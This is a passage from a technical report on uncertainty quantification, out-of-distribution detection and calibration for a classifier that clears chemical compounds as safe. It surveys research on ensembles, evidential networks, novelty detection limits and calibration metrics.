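Here a is the penalty for an error on an accepted in-distribution input, b the penalty for accepting an OOD input and c the penalty for rejecting an in-distribution one. The three are scaled to add up to 1 and reflect how common OOD inputs are. The rule reduces to Chow's rule if b is zero, and depends only on the density ratio if a is zero. The system should always reject an input that could not have come from the training population.

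Their formula assigns the same loss to every accepted OOD input. But a laboratory loses nothing by clearing a harmless OOD compound, so the version for clearing includes the hazardous share h.

Narasimhan and colleagues also show that rejecting low-confidence predictions can fail badly when OOD inputs belong to a class missing from training, because the classifier divides all the probability among the classes it was trained on. Suppose a compound has a 49.9% chance of being harmless, a 0.1% chance of being toxic in a familiar way and a 50% chance of being toxic in a way not seen in training. Even a classifier that has learned the familiar classes perfectly rescales the first two figures to 99.8% and 0.2%. It gives the same output for a compound that really is 99.8% likely to be harmless, so no threshold on that output can separate the two compounds.

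Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, start from a different goal and also arrive at a straight line. The user sets the smallest acceptable share m of in-distribution inputs that the system must accept, and a weight α for the harm of accepting OOD inputs. The system should then minimize a weighted sum of its error rate on accepted in-distribution inputs and the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The best score to threshold is

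expected loss of the prediction + g × αm / (1 − α)

With α = 0.5 and m = 0.9, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9. Franc and colleagues consider it an advantage that the user doesn't need to know the share of OOD inputs, which is usually unknown and may change. For clearing, this is also a drawback, because if the share doubles, the expected loss from clearing rises and some verdicts should change, but a fixed α would not reflect that.

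Both rules need the density ratio, which depends on a population that the developers have not sampled. Franc and colleagues prove that in-distribution data alone are not, in general, enough to learn the best rule. Both groups therefore propose collecting unlabelled inputs from actual use, which include both familiar and OOD cases.

Narasimhan and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that replaces the density ratio with an existing novelty score. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and the OOD inputs came from eight other image collections. With one novelty score, the rule had the lowest combined risk on five of the eight, but with another it did worse than a simple confidence threshold on all eight, so the right formula helps little if the novelty score is poor.

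### Unified uncertainty calibration

Many systems reject an input if its novelty score is above a threshold and otherwise classify it as usual. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, find three faults in this method. Rejection depends only on the novelty score, so ambiguity and novelty cannot together cause a rejection. The system also accepts or rejects with total confidence, and it has no way to correct a novelty score that rises too slowly. They call this score "epistemic uncertainty", but it measures how unusual the input is, which this report calls OOD uncertainty.

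Their alternative adds an "unknown" class to the classifier. The developers set aside some labelled in-distribution examples and relabel the 5% with the highest novelty scores as unknown. They then fit a curve that converts the novelty score into a raw score for the new class, so that the final probabilities match the labels as well as possible. For a new input, the classifier converts all the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. A compound might receive 0.979 for harmless, 0.001 for hazardous and 0.020 for unknown. If 30% of unknown compounds are hazardous, the overall hazard probability is again 0.007.

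However, the 0.020 is not the chance that the compound is OOD. The fitting step used no OOD inputs and labelled 5% of the familiar examples as unknown by design. The laboratory would still have to find out how often compounds with that figure are OOD.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested the method on ImageNet with four novelty scores. The error rate fell most on an OOD collection of nature photographs, from 58.5% to 51.1%, with a score based on the nearest familiar examples. The same score lowered the error rate only from 87.1% to 85.1% on OOD images that closely resemble ImageNet classes. No error rate changed by more than half a percentage point on ordinary ImageNet images, and errors increased slightly on artificially corrupted ones.

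The choice of novelty score mattered more than the combination method. On another collection of near-lookalikes, the old recipe had an error rate of 77.2% with a score based on the highest raw class score and 30.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. But the Mahalanobis version made more errors on ordinary test images, 34.1% compared with 25.2%, counting needless rejections as errors.

The method has a weakness for clearing because a very high raw score for "harmless" can outweigh the novelty score. In the one-feature example above, a typical harmless compound had a raw score of 4.6, and the novel one, far outside the training data, had 16.1. If the fitted curve gives both a raw score of 10 for "unknown", the typical compound has a 99.5% probability of being unknown and the novel one only 0.2%. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that the old recipe would reject such overconfident cases, while theirs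 accepts them. They suggest a novelty score that grows faster than the class scores. The straight-line rule avoids the problem because a hazard probability can't be negative, so it can't cancel out a large density ratio.

### The argument for reporting all three

The case for reporting all three kinds of uncertainty is that people can respond to each differently. The disputed compound needs another measurement, and the scarce one needs more labelled examples. If many novel compounds arrive, the laboratory should stop using the classifier for that part of chemistry until it has suitable data. If the classifier reports only "refer", the laboratory cannot tell which of these to do.

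The kind of uncertainty only loosely determines the right response, though. A high aleatoric estimate doesn't show that a useful further measurement exists, and more labelled examples would help with novel compounds as well as scarce ones. A toxicologist who is going to test the compound anyway may not need to know why the classifier referred it. The developers do, but they could find the reason in a log instead of seeing it with every verdict.

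A more basic objection is that someone with correct beliefs needs only the overall hazard probability, p, to make a single decision. Clearing a compound has an expected cost of 1,000p and a review costs 5, whatever the source of the uncertainty. If a disputed compound and a scarce one both have a p of 0.003, the laboratory should clear both, because the expected cost of clearing each is only 3. Adding a penalty for epistemic uncertainty would count the same doubt twice and send some compounds to review when clearing them would cost less.

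I think the objection is right about single decisions, but a classifier that clears cases makes many decisions. Suppose 1,000 compounds of one type arrive, each with a hazard probability of 0.003. In one scenario, long experience has shown that 0.3% of the type are hazardous. In the other, there is a 99% chance that the whole type is harmless and a 1% chance that 30% of it is hazardous. The laboratory can clear all 1,000, or test 20 first and refer the rest if a hazard among the 20 shows that the type is a bad one.

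| Strategy | Rate known to be 0.3% | 1% chance of a 30% rate, otherwise zero |
|---|---|---|
| Clear all 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Test 20, then decide | 3,040 | about 150 |

The figures are expected costs. When the rate is known, the laboratory learns nothing from the tests, and they cost slightly more than they save. In the second scenario, 20 tests would almost certainly expose a bad type and would cut the expected cost by 95%. The average probability is the same in both columns, so only the epistemic uncertainty shows that testing is worthwhile.

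The objection also assumes correct beliefs, which is the assumption most likely to fail for OOD inputs. In the earlier example, the overall probability of 0.007 came mostly from two rough estimates, the 2% chance that the compound was OOD and the 30% hazard rate. If the rate were 10%, the overall probability would be about 0.003 and the verdict would change to "clear". To notice this and question the estimates, a reviewer needs to see them and the prediction of 0.001 as well as the final figure.

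A classifier that clears cases as safe must take all three kinds of uncertainty into account, but it doesn't have to report all three. Separate figures are useful only to people who can check them or act on the difference. The aleatoric figure is probably the least useful, because anyone who has the predictive probability and the epistemic figure can calculate it by subtraction. The novelty score is the hardest to do without, since the models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer.

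### Knowing when to ask

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a similar problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend. It illustrates the problem with a parable about the US army, in which a neural network seemed to have learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network had actually learned to recognize the weather, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days.

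The story is best treated as a thought experiment. The training photographs fit two rules equally well, one about brightness and one about the type of tank. If "American" counts as safe, a classifier that learned the brightness rule would falsely clear a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. Taylor and colleagues use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for noticing that the data fit more than one rule and asking a person only when the choice between them matters.

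An ensemble might not detect the problem. Brightness is the simpler rule, so every network might learn it and give the same answer for the Soviet tank on a cloudy day. A novelty score based on features that record only brightness would fail too. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian classifier could become uncertain here if one of its variables represented how much light levels matter, but they concede that finding the right variables is difficult.

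Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a stricter approach in 2008, called KWIK learning, for "knows what it knows". As Taylor and colleagues describe it, the learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it refuses, and a person supplies the label. In the tank example, a photograph of an American tank in bright sunshine would make the two hypotheses disagree, and the person's label would eliminate the one about brightness. If the labels contain no errors, each label supplied after a refusal eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with ten can refuse at most nine times.

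KWIK learning does not assume that new inputs come from the same population as earlier ones, but it does require one of its hypotheses to be correct. If none is, the remaining ones can agree on a wrong answer. In 2016, efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and a variant that tolerates some missing hypotheses could need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of input features.

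Applied to clearing, the approach would refer a compound unless every remaining hypothesis put its hazard probability below 0.005, which is stricter than Chow's rule. In the scenario with a 1% chance of a bad type, Chow's rule would clear the first compound because the average is 0.003, whereas a KWIK learner would refer it and learn from the result. The table shows why this can be the better policy for a long series. But if every hypothesis gives a disputed compound a 50% chance of being hazardous, a KWIK learner can report that probability without refusing, so the laboratory still needs a cost threshold to refer the compound.

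Taylor and colleagues also propose "conservative concepts", which leave out atypical examples and edge cases. They imagine a system that learns from 10,000 screwdrivers and then has to make one. If its concept is too broad, it might make a tiny screwdriver because that is cheaper. If it is too narrow, only exact copies of the training examples count. They suggest, among other things, including only unambiguously positive cases. A clearing classifier could likewise count only unambiguously safe cases as "safe".

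Edge cases matter more when someone is searching for them. A chemist who uses software to find molecules that the classifier will clear may end up with many that it cleared wrongly. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an army that disguises its tanks after learning about the classifier, and note that spammers already adapt to filters. The share of OOD inputs then depends on the classifier itself, so an estimate made before deployment, such as 1%, may soon be too low.

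## What theory says the training data cannot reveal

In the tank parable, more photographs taken in the same weather would not have shown which of the two rules was right. Young has reduced this situation to two kinds of input and one hidden fact, making it possible to prove what the training data cannot reveal. Other researchers have proved related limits on ensembles, networks that output a distribution, and novelty detection.

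### A hidden fact about untested compounds

In a chemical version of Young's construction, no training compound contains a certain ring of atoms, and half of the training compounds, chosen at random, are hazardous. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If J is 1, every compound with the ring is hazardous, and if J is 0, none is. J has no effect on compounds without the ring. In Young's notation, X = 0 for an input without the ring and X = 1 for an input with it, so all the training data have X = 0, but the classifier has to predict a label at X = 1.

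Any set of training labels is as probable if J is 1 as if J is 0. By Bayes' rule, such labels leave the odds on J at one to one, however many compounds the laboratory has tested. The hazard probability of a ring compound therefore stays at 0.5 and its total uncertainty at 0.693 nats. J determines the compound's label, so the aleatoric part is zero and all of the uncertainty is epistemic under the entropy split. Testing a single ring compound reveals J and removes all of this uncertainty.

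This is a problem for anyone who defines epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. By that definition, the doubt about the ring is not epistemic, so it would have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) states that more data are certain to reduce the uncertainty only if they sufficiently cover the input space, a condition the definition leaves out. One could reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young answers that this reply concedes the point, because one then has to specify which data.

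Young therefore distinguishes three classes of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden fact. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the usual source. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source. The disputed, scarce and novel compounds are examples of these classes, in that order, as long as chemists know nothing else about the novel compound's structure.

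In the construction, a correct classifier would give the ring compound a 50% chance of being hazardous, and the laboratory would refer it. The danger arises if the classifier's built-in assumptions instead put that chance at only 0.1%. Training doesn't change this figure, which is below the 0.5% threshold, so the classifier clears every ring compound. None of the thousands of laboratory tests bears on the figure, although it looks as if it came from them. A neural network has no explicit starting assumption of this kind, so its prediction for the ring depends on how its design and training procedure happen to extrapolate.

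The result can hold even when a few training compounds contain the ring. In a noisier version of the example, ring compounds are hazardous 10% or 90% of the time, depending on J. The uncertainty is then 0.325 nats aleatoric and 0.368 nats epistemic. If one in 10,000 training compounds contains the ring, Young's bounds imply that at least a quarter of the epistemic part remains until the laboratory has collected about 7,800 compounds. Deliberately testing ten ring compounds would reduce the epistemic part to 0.006 nats or less.

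Ordinary data can even increase the epistemic part. In one of Young's simulations, it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of ordinary data points grew from 2 to 32. This small increase makes sense because mutual information is symmetric, so the epistemic part also measures how much the missing label would reveal about the hidden fact, and the extra data make that label easier to interpret.

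### Agreement without knowledge

Young proves that under some conditions the networks in an ensemble will not disagree about the ring. Suppose developers train each network on many simulated problems, where J is 1 in half of them and 0 in the other half. The prediction with the lowest expected loss for a ring compound is then 0.5. If the networks can express this prediction, if no other prediction does as well and if training succeeds, every network learns to predict 0.5. Their disagreement goes to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same.

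In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly, half the members would predict 10% and the other half 90%. Successful training removes this spread. In Young's experiments on the noisy version, disagreement within ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the correct value was 0.368 throughout.

The disputed compound also produces five predictions of 0.5, so the entropy split would label the ring compound as ambiguous. Developers who trusted the label would see no reason to add ring compounds to the training data. The laboratory would keep paying to review each one, although a few tests would settle the question for the whole type.

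Most deep ensembles learn from one fixed dataset, not from many simulated problems. For this case, Young analyzes linear models with more parameters than training examples. Training changes only the combinations of parameters that affect predictions on the training examples, and leaves the rest at their random starting values. The models' disagreement about a new input therefore comes from those starting values. Doubling the scale of the starting values quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the data are the same. Young expects real ensembles to fall somewhere between the two cases, but the proofs do not cover them directly.

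Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more favorable to ensembles. They start from the bootstrap, which repeatedly assigns new random weights to the training examples and trains a new model on them. They prove that the disagreement among these models approaches the correct mutual information as the dataset grows. Part of this disagreement comes from the reweighted data and part from the randomness of training. A deep ensemble captures only the part from training, but that part was larger in their experiments.

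The two results are compatible because the bootstrap proof assumes that the chosen type of model contains the true relationship and that the data can identify the model's parameters. A hidden bit that affects no training label violates the second assumption. Jain and Bates therefore give some reason to trust an ensemble's uncertainty estimate for the scarce compound, but not for the novel one.

### Systematic errors that look like noise

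The assumption that the model type contains the truth also matters. In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman examine what happens when a model is systematically wrong. They divide a model's expected loss into three parts: aleatoric noise in the labels, variance and bias. Variance is how much the predictions would change with another training set or another random start. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all such changes. It arises if the model type is too simple, and also from regularization, the measures developers take to keep a model from memorizing its training data.

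Bias is epistemic, since a better model would remove it. But the members of an ensemble share it, so it does not show up in their disagreement. It shows up in the aleatoric estimate instead, because a network learns to estimate noise from the gaps between its predictions and the labels, and these gaps also contain its systematic errors.

Jiménez and colleagues show this with an artificial curve. The left side oscillates rapidly and has almost no noise, while the right side is smooth and noisy. An ensemble of networks failed to follow the oscillations, so its predictions there were clearly wrong. Yet its epistemic estimate there was low, and its aleatoric estimate was too high.

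The same can happen in classification, and it can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose a chemical group makes a compound hazardous at one end of the molecule but is harmless at the other, and both positions are equally common. A heavily regularized network might fail to learn to use the position, and so predict a 0.5 probability of hazard for all these compounds. If every member of the ensemble does this, the split gives 0.693 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The laboratory would then look for a more reliable test, although its existing tests already give a consistent result for each compound. It needs a model that can use the position, or more labelled examples.

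Referral at least prevents a false clearance in this example, but when hazards are rare, bias can cause one. A family of 1,000 compounds might include four that share an unusual feature and are all hazardous, while the rest are harmless. A model that ignores the feature gives every compound a hazard probability of 0.4%, which is below the 0.5% threshold, so the classifier clears them all. With the earlier costs, the four false clearances cost 4,000 units, whereas reviewing only those four compounds would have cost 20. The ensemble members agree, and the predicted rate of 0.4% matches the observed rate, so neither comparison reveals the error.

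Jiménez and colleagues also find that the usual methods miss part of the variance. They trained models on 20 separately generated datasets, with 10 random starts for each, and compared the spread with the estimate from an ordinary ensemble. The ensemble's estimate was too low because its members learn from the same data. Bootstrap ensembles also gave estimates that were too low. Jain and Bates agree that ensembles omit the variation between datasets, so the two groups differ mainly over how much is missing.

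For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with experts' help. A high estimate can therefore justify referring a case, but a low one cannot justify clearing it. The check on held-out data must also include subgroups, because an overall error rate would hide the four compounds.

### Why labels do not reward honest uncertainty

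Evidential networks output a distribution over the hazard probability, so they do not need an ensemble. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that training these networks on ordinary labels does not reward them for representing their uncertainty faithfully. A laboratory can observe whether a compound is hazardous, but it cannot observe the true hazard probability or measure how uncertain the network should be.

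The squared error shows the problem most simply. The training loss draws a probability from the network's distribution, takes its squared distance from the label (1 for hazardous, 0 for harmless) and averages over all such draws. This average equals

(mean − label)² + variance

where the mean and variance are those of the distribution. A flat distribution between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.083, so its loss is 0.333 for either label. A distribution concentrated entirely at 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25. Spreading out always costs something and never gains anything.

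The network with the lowest loss therefore assigns complete certainty to a single probability. If three of ten compounds of a type were hazardous, it puts all the weight on 0.3, just as it would if 3,000 of 10,000 were. Bengs and colleagues prove this for every convex loss, including squared error and logarithmic loss.

To counter this tendency, developers add a penalty for departing from the flat distribution. The weight of the penalty, λ, then largely determines the result. Bengs and colleagues simulated a case in which the true probability is 0.5. The table shows the entropy of the distribution with the lowest loss. An entropy of 0 means complete certainty, and the flat distribution has an entropy of 9.97.

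| Penalty weight λ | 10 examples | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

With the smallest weight λ, ten examples are enough for complete certainty, while with the largest, about half the maximum entropy remains after 100,000 examples. Bengs and colleagues prove that both failures are general. If λ is too small, the distribution shows no uncertainty at any sample size, and if it is too large, the uncertainty never disappears. Their bounds may leave a usable range in between. Lowering λ as the data grow would also help, but the developers would then be setting the uncertainty by hand.

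A flat distribution is also hard to interpret. If the true hazard probability is 0.5, concentrating the distribution there barely improves the loss, so the network may output a broad one no matter how much data it has. Ignorance and ambiguity then look the same, although these networks were meant to distinguish them.

These proofs concern repeated labels for a single input and this training method, so they do not apply to ensembles. But they mean that a rule such as "clear only if the epistemic figure is below 0.1" has no fixed meaning for an evidential network, because a developer could move compounds across the limit by changing λ.

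### Confidence far from the data

In the earlier one-feature example, the classifier was most confident about the novel compound, which was far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens in a very common type of network. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores change linearly with the input.

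An input that moves outward in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that extends to infinity. There, the gap between the highest raw score and the others grows in proportion to the distance, so the probability of the highest class approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction. The exception is a region where two classes have identical slopes, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

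The theorem does not determine which class gets the highest score. For a clearing classifier it may be "harmless", since nothing constrains that score far from the data. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate a network, slows the growth in confidence but does not stop it. Referring low-confidence cases does not catch these inputs, because they have the highest confidence.

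A radial basis function network behaves differently, because each training example's contribution to the output fades with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that the class probabilities become almost equal far from every example. With two classes, the hazard probability would approach 0.5 and the system would refer the case.

The theorem also requires inputs that can become arbitrarily large, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For images, Hein and colleagues propose adding noise images to the training data and training the network to give every class the same probability on them. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections. A compound with a new structure may not be far from the training data in the theorem's sense, because all its measured properties may lie within the usual range.

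### When a novelty detector can exist

A separate novelty score might detect unfamiliar cases that the class probabilities miss. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when a detector trained only on in-distribution data can succeed. They call out-of-distribution detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as the training set grows, for every combination of populations under consideration.

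If in-distribution and OOD inputs overlap, an algorithm generally cannot learn from the training data which inputs to reject. Suppose a type of compound makes up a tenth of the in-distribution inputs and also a tenth of the OOD inputs. The detector should accept the type if 1% of all incoming compounds are OOD, and reject it if 99% are. The training data are the same in both situations, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the same work, proves a similar limit for scores that only have to rank in-distribution inputs above OOD ones, so knowing the share of OOD inputs would not remove every obstacle.

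Even without overlap, the problem can be unsolvable. However many training compounds there are, an OOD compound could lie in any gap between them. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, learning is possible for all separate populations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the limit does not depend on the type of model. If a share α of the inputs is OOD, then for any algorithm some pair of separate populations gives an expected error of at least α(1 − α). With 10% OOD inputs, this minimum is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

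These are worst cases, and both groups also prove positive results. The most useful one for clearing assumes that every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from the in-distribution population, so no OOD input can lie within τ of a training example. The detector accepts an input if it is within τ of at least one training example and refers it otherwise. With training compounds at feature values of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.9 and a τ of 0.5, it would accept any value from 1.5 to 3.4.

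Such a detector never accepts an OOD input. It does refer some familiar ones, but less often as the training set grows. If the in-distribution population has a known maximum extent, Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without that limit, the detector still works given enough examples, but no fixed number is enough for every population.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the populations have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between them. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that detection is possible for images that differ clearly in both content and style, but they don't expect any single algorithm to work everywhere.

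### Which assumptions can be checked

The required gap is an assumption about compounds that nobody has collected yet, so the training data can help refute it but cannot confirm it. Developers can leave a known type of compound out of the training data and measure how close its members come to the remaining examples. If any member comes closer than τ, the assumption is false for that type, but finding none that close is little evidence about the next unfamiliar type. Like any novelty score, the result also depends on the features used.

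Testing a compound from outside the usual stream is more informative. One label settles the question in Young's construction, and a few settle it in the noisy version. But it is hard to know which compound to order. If one incoming compound in 10,000 has the ring, a random audit would have to cover about 10,000 compounds to find one. A chemist who notices that the ring is missing from the training data can buy a compound that has it.

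Unlabelled inputs from actual use can help detect a change in the population. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) describes algorithms that compare these inputs with the training data and either accept or reject a classifier for the new population. If the two populations are the same, the algorithm must accept with high probability. Without testing any ring compounds, a laboratory could detect that they have begun to arrive. But an accepted classifier's accuracy also depends on how the labels in the two populations are related, which unlabelled inputs cannot show, and the paper calls learning "hopeless" if there is no relation.

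*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) describes algorithms whose predictions come with a guarantee of correctness even if the new population is arbitrary. The guarantee depends on standard assumptions of learning theory, much as KWIK learning requires one of its hypotheses to be right. For the ring, a learner that treats both values of J as possible cannot give this guarantee and has to refer the compound.

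Young also proposes a statistical test. If the usual data carry no information about the hidden fact, the true epistemic uncertainty cannot fall as the data accumulate, so a significant fall shows that they do carry some. In simulations, the test gave the right answer in all ten runs on each of two control problems. The test requires developers to know all the possible relationships and their starting probabilities, which they do in a simulation but rarely in a laboratory. If the measured uncertainty stays flat, that does not prove the data are uninformative, because they may be reducing the uncertainty very slowly.

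Restricting the domain of use is the easiest condition to enforce. A laboratory can let the classifier clear only compounds whose structural parts all appear often enough in the training data and whose measured properties all fall within the training range. Software can check both requirements before the classifier runs. The rule would refer any compound with the ring, and the property limits would exclude the distant inputs to which Hein and colleagues' theorem applies. It would not detect the four hazardous compounds in the family of 1,000, because they are inside the domain. To find those, somebody has to think of the right subgroup among the compounds that the classifier clears and run labelled tests on it.

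## How calibration is measured

Labelled tests on cleared compounds can also show whether the classifier's probabilities are right. In a calibrated classifier, 2% of the compounds with a predicted hazard probability of 2% are hazardous. The most common measure of calibration can give an excellent score even when a classifier clears three times as many hazardous compounds as its probabilities imply.

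### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration in terms of confidence, the probability a classifier assigns to the class it predicts. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so developers sort predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

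A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for every bin. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin contains. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

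When a classifier is used to clear compounds as safe, it is more useful to compare the predicted hazard probability with the actual share of hazardous compounds. The table shows this comparison for an invented test of 10,000 compounds.

| Predicted hazard probability | Compounds | Hazards expected | Hazards found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,900 | about 10 | about 30 (0.3%) | 0.002 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60 (60%) | 0 |

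ECE = 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.00198

This is well below the 0.04 to 0.10 that Guo and colleagues typically measured for uncorrected networks, yet the compounds that the laboratory would clear contain three times as many hazards as predicted. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, is the largest gap in any bin, also only 0.002 here. A gap of 0.2 percentage points is trivial at a predicted risk of 60% but is a threefold error at 0.1%. The ratio of hazards found to hazards expected among the cleared compounds, here 3, shows the problem much better.

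The threshold determines whether the error changes any verdicts. At the earlier threshold of 0.5%, clearing a compound with a true hazard probability of 0.3% is still correct, although the laboratory would plan for 10 false clearances and get 30. At a threshold of 0.2%, the laboratory should have referred all 9,900 compounds.

Measuring only confidence can also hide errors that differ by class. For example, a classifier gives 1,000 compounds a 2% probability of being hazardous, and 4% of them are. It gives another 1,000 a 98% probability, and all of them are hazardous. Its confidence in the predicted class is 98% for both groups, but its accuracy is 96% for the first and 100% for the second. If both groups share a bin, the average accuracy is 98% and the ECE is zero, even though the first group contains 40 hazardous compounds instead of the predicted 20. A classifier that clears cases as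 safe therefore needs calibration for the hazardous class itself, particularly at low probabilities.

### Bins and sample size

Errors can also cancel within a bin. With 15 bins of equal width, as Guo and colleagues used, the lowest bin covers hazard probabilities from 0 to 6.7%, which includes every prediction near a 0.5% threshold. If the classifier predicts 0.1% for half the compounds in this bin and 0.5% for the other half, but 0.3% of each half are hazardous, the bin shows no gap because the average prediction matches the hazard rate.

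Bins of equal width may contain very different numbers of cases. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ten bins with equal numbers of compounds, because sparsely filled bins can exaggerate the calibration error when one class is much more common. This makes the estimate more stable, but in the example of 10,000 compounds it would still be about 0.002.

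Expected calibration error (ECE) exaggerates miscalibration on small test sets because it counts every gap between predicted and observed rates as positive, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. If a bin contains 25 compounds that each have a true hazard probability of 60%, the observed share of hazardous compounds will differ from 60% by about 8 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a substantial ECE.

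Small tests can miss real errors. If the laboratory tests only 1,000 of the cleared compounds, it expects one hazard and will find about three. A calibrated classifier would produce three or more about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault. If the laboratory tests all 9,900 and finds 30 hazards instead of the expected 10, chance is not a plausible explanation.

### Proper scoring rules

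About 0.9% of the 10,000 compounds are hazardous. A classifier that assigned this probability to every compound would have an ECE of zero, but it could not distinguish hazardous compounds from harmless ones. Proper scoring rules, which give the true probabilities the best expected score, avoid this problem. The two most common are the Brier score and the log loss, and lower scores are better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for hazardous, 0 for harmless). The log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

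| Classifier | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0020 | 0.00537 | 0.0282 |
| 0.1% corrected to 0.3% | 0 | 0.00536 | 0.0269 |
| 0.9% for every compound | 0 | 0.00889 | 0.0512 |

Both scores rank the uninformative classifier last. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines the calibration of language models that act as judges, uses both as its main measures and treats ECE as secondary.

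The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between predicted and observed frequencies, which here is 0.99 × 0.002² = 0.000004. The refinement part is the score that would remain after correcting every predicted probability, which here is 0.00536. It falls as the classifier gets better at separating hazardous from harmless compounds. Refinement makes up nearly all of the original classifier's score, so eliminating the threefold error would improve the score by less than 0.1%.

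Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) list this insensitivity to rare events as a drawback of the Brier score in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. The log loss improves by almost 5% in the example, which makes it the better choice for clearing. They also note a drawback of the log loss, which is that it can overemphasize extreme probabilities. A hazardous compound given a 0.1% probability of being hazardous adds 6.9 to the total before averaging, and one given a probability of one in a billion adds 20.7. A few such compounds can dominate the score, but they are also the false clearances the classifier was most confident about.

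### Calibration within subgroups

The 30 hazards among the 9,900 compounds may not be spread evenly. For example, 900 of the compounds might belong to one chemical family in which 3% are hazardous, compared with 0.03% of the other 9,000. The family would then contain 27 hazards, with about three elsewhere. If the developers raised every prediction from 0.1% to 0.3%, the ECE would fall to zero, but the laboratory would still clear the whole family because 0.3% is below the 0.5% threshold. At the earlier costs, the 27 false clearances would cost 27,000 units, while reviewing all 900 compounds would cost 4,500.

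Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every subgroup in a large collection. The subgroups can overlap, such as "contains a nitro group" and "has more than 30 atoms". The algorithm searches for a subgroup in which predictions in a certain range are too high or too low, adjusts them, and repeats until it finds no sizeable gap. In the example, it would raise the family's hazard probability to about 3%, and the laboratory would refer those compounds.

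This method only works for subgroups that are in the collection and covered by the labelled data. The earlier family with four hazardous compounds among 1,000 would still be a problem unless someone had included the feature that the four share. Sample size also limits the method. At a predicted hazard probability of 0.1%, a subgroup of 900 should contain about one hazard. Finding 27 would clearly show that the prediction is too low, but two or three could be chance.

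### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of 2017 were much less calibrated than the small ones of a decade before. They suggested that this was because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the log loss further only by making the predictions more confident. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose.

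Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw class scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less confident. Developers choose the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out of training. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this reduced one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the same network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of the held-out examples.

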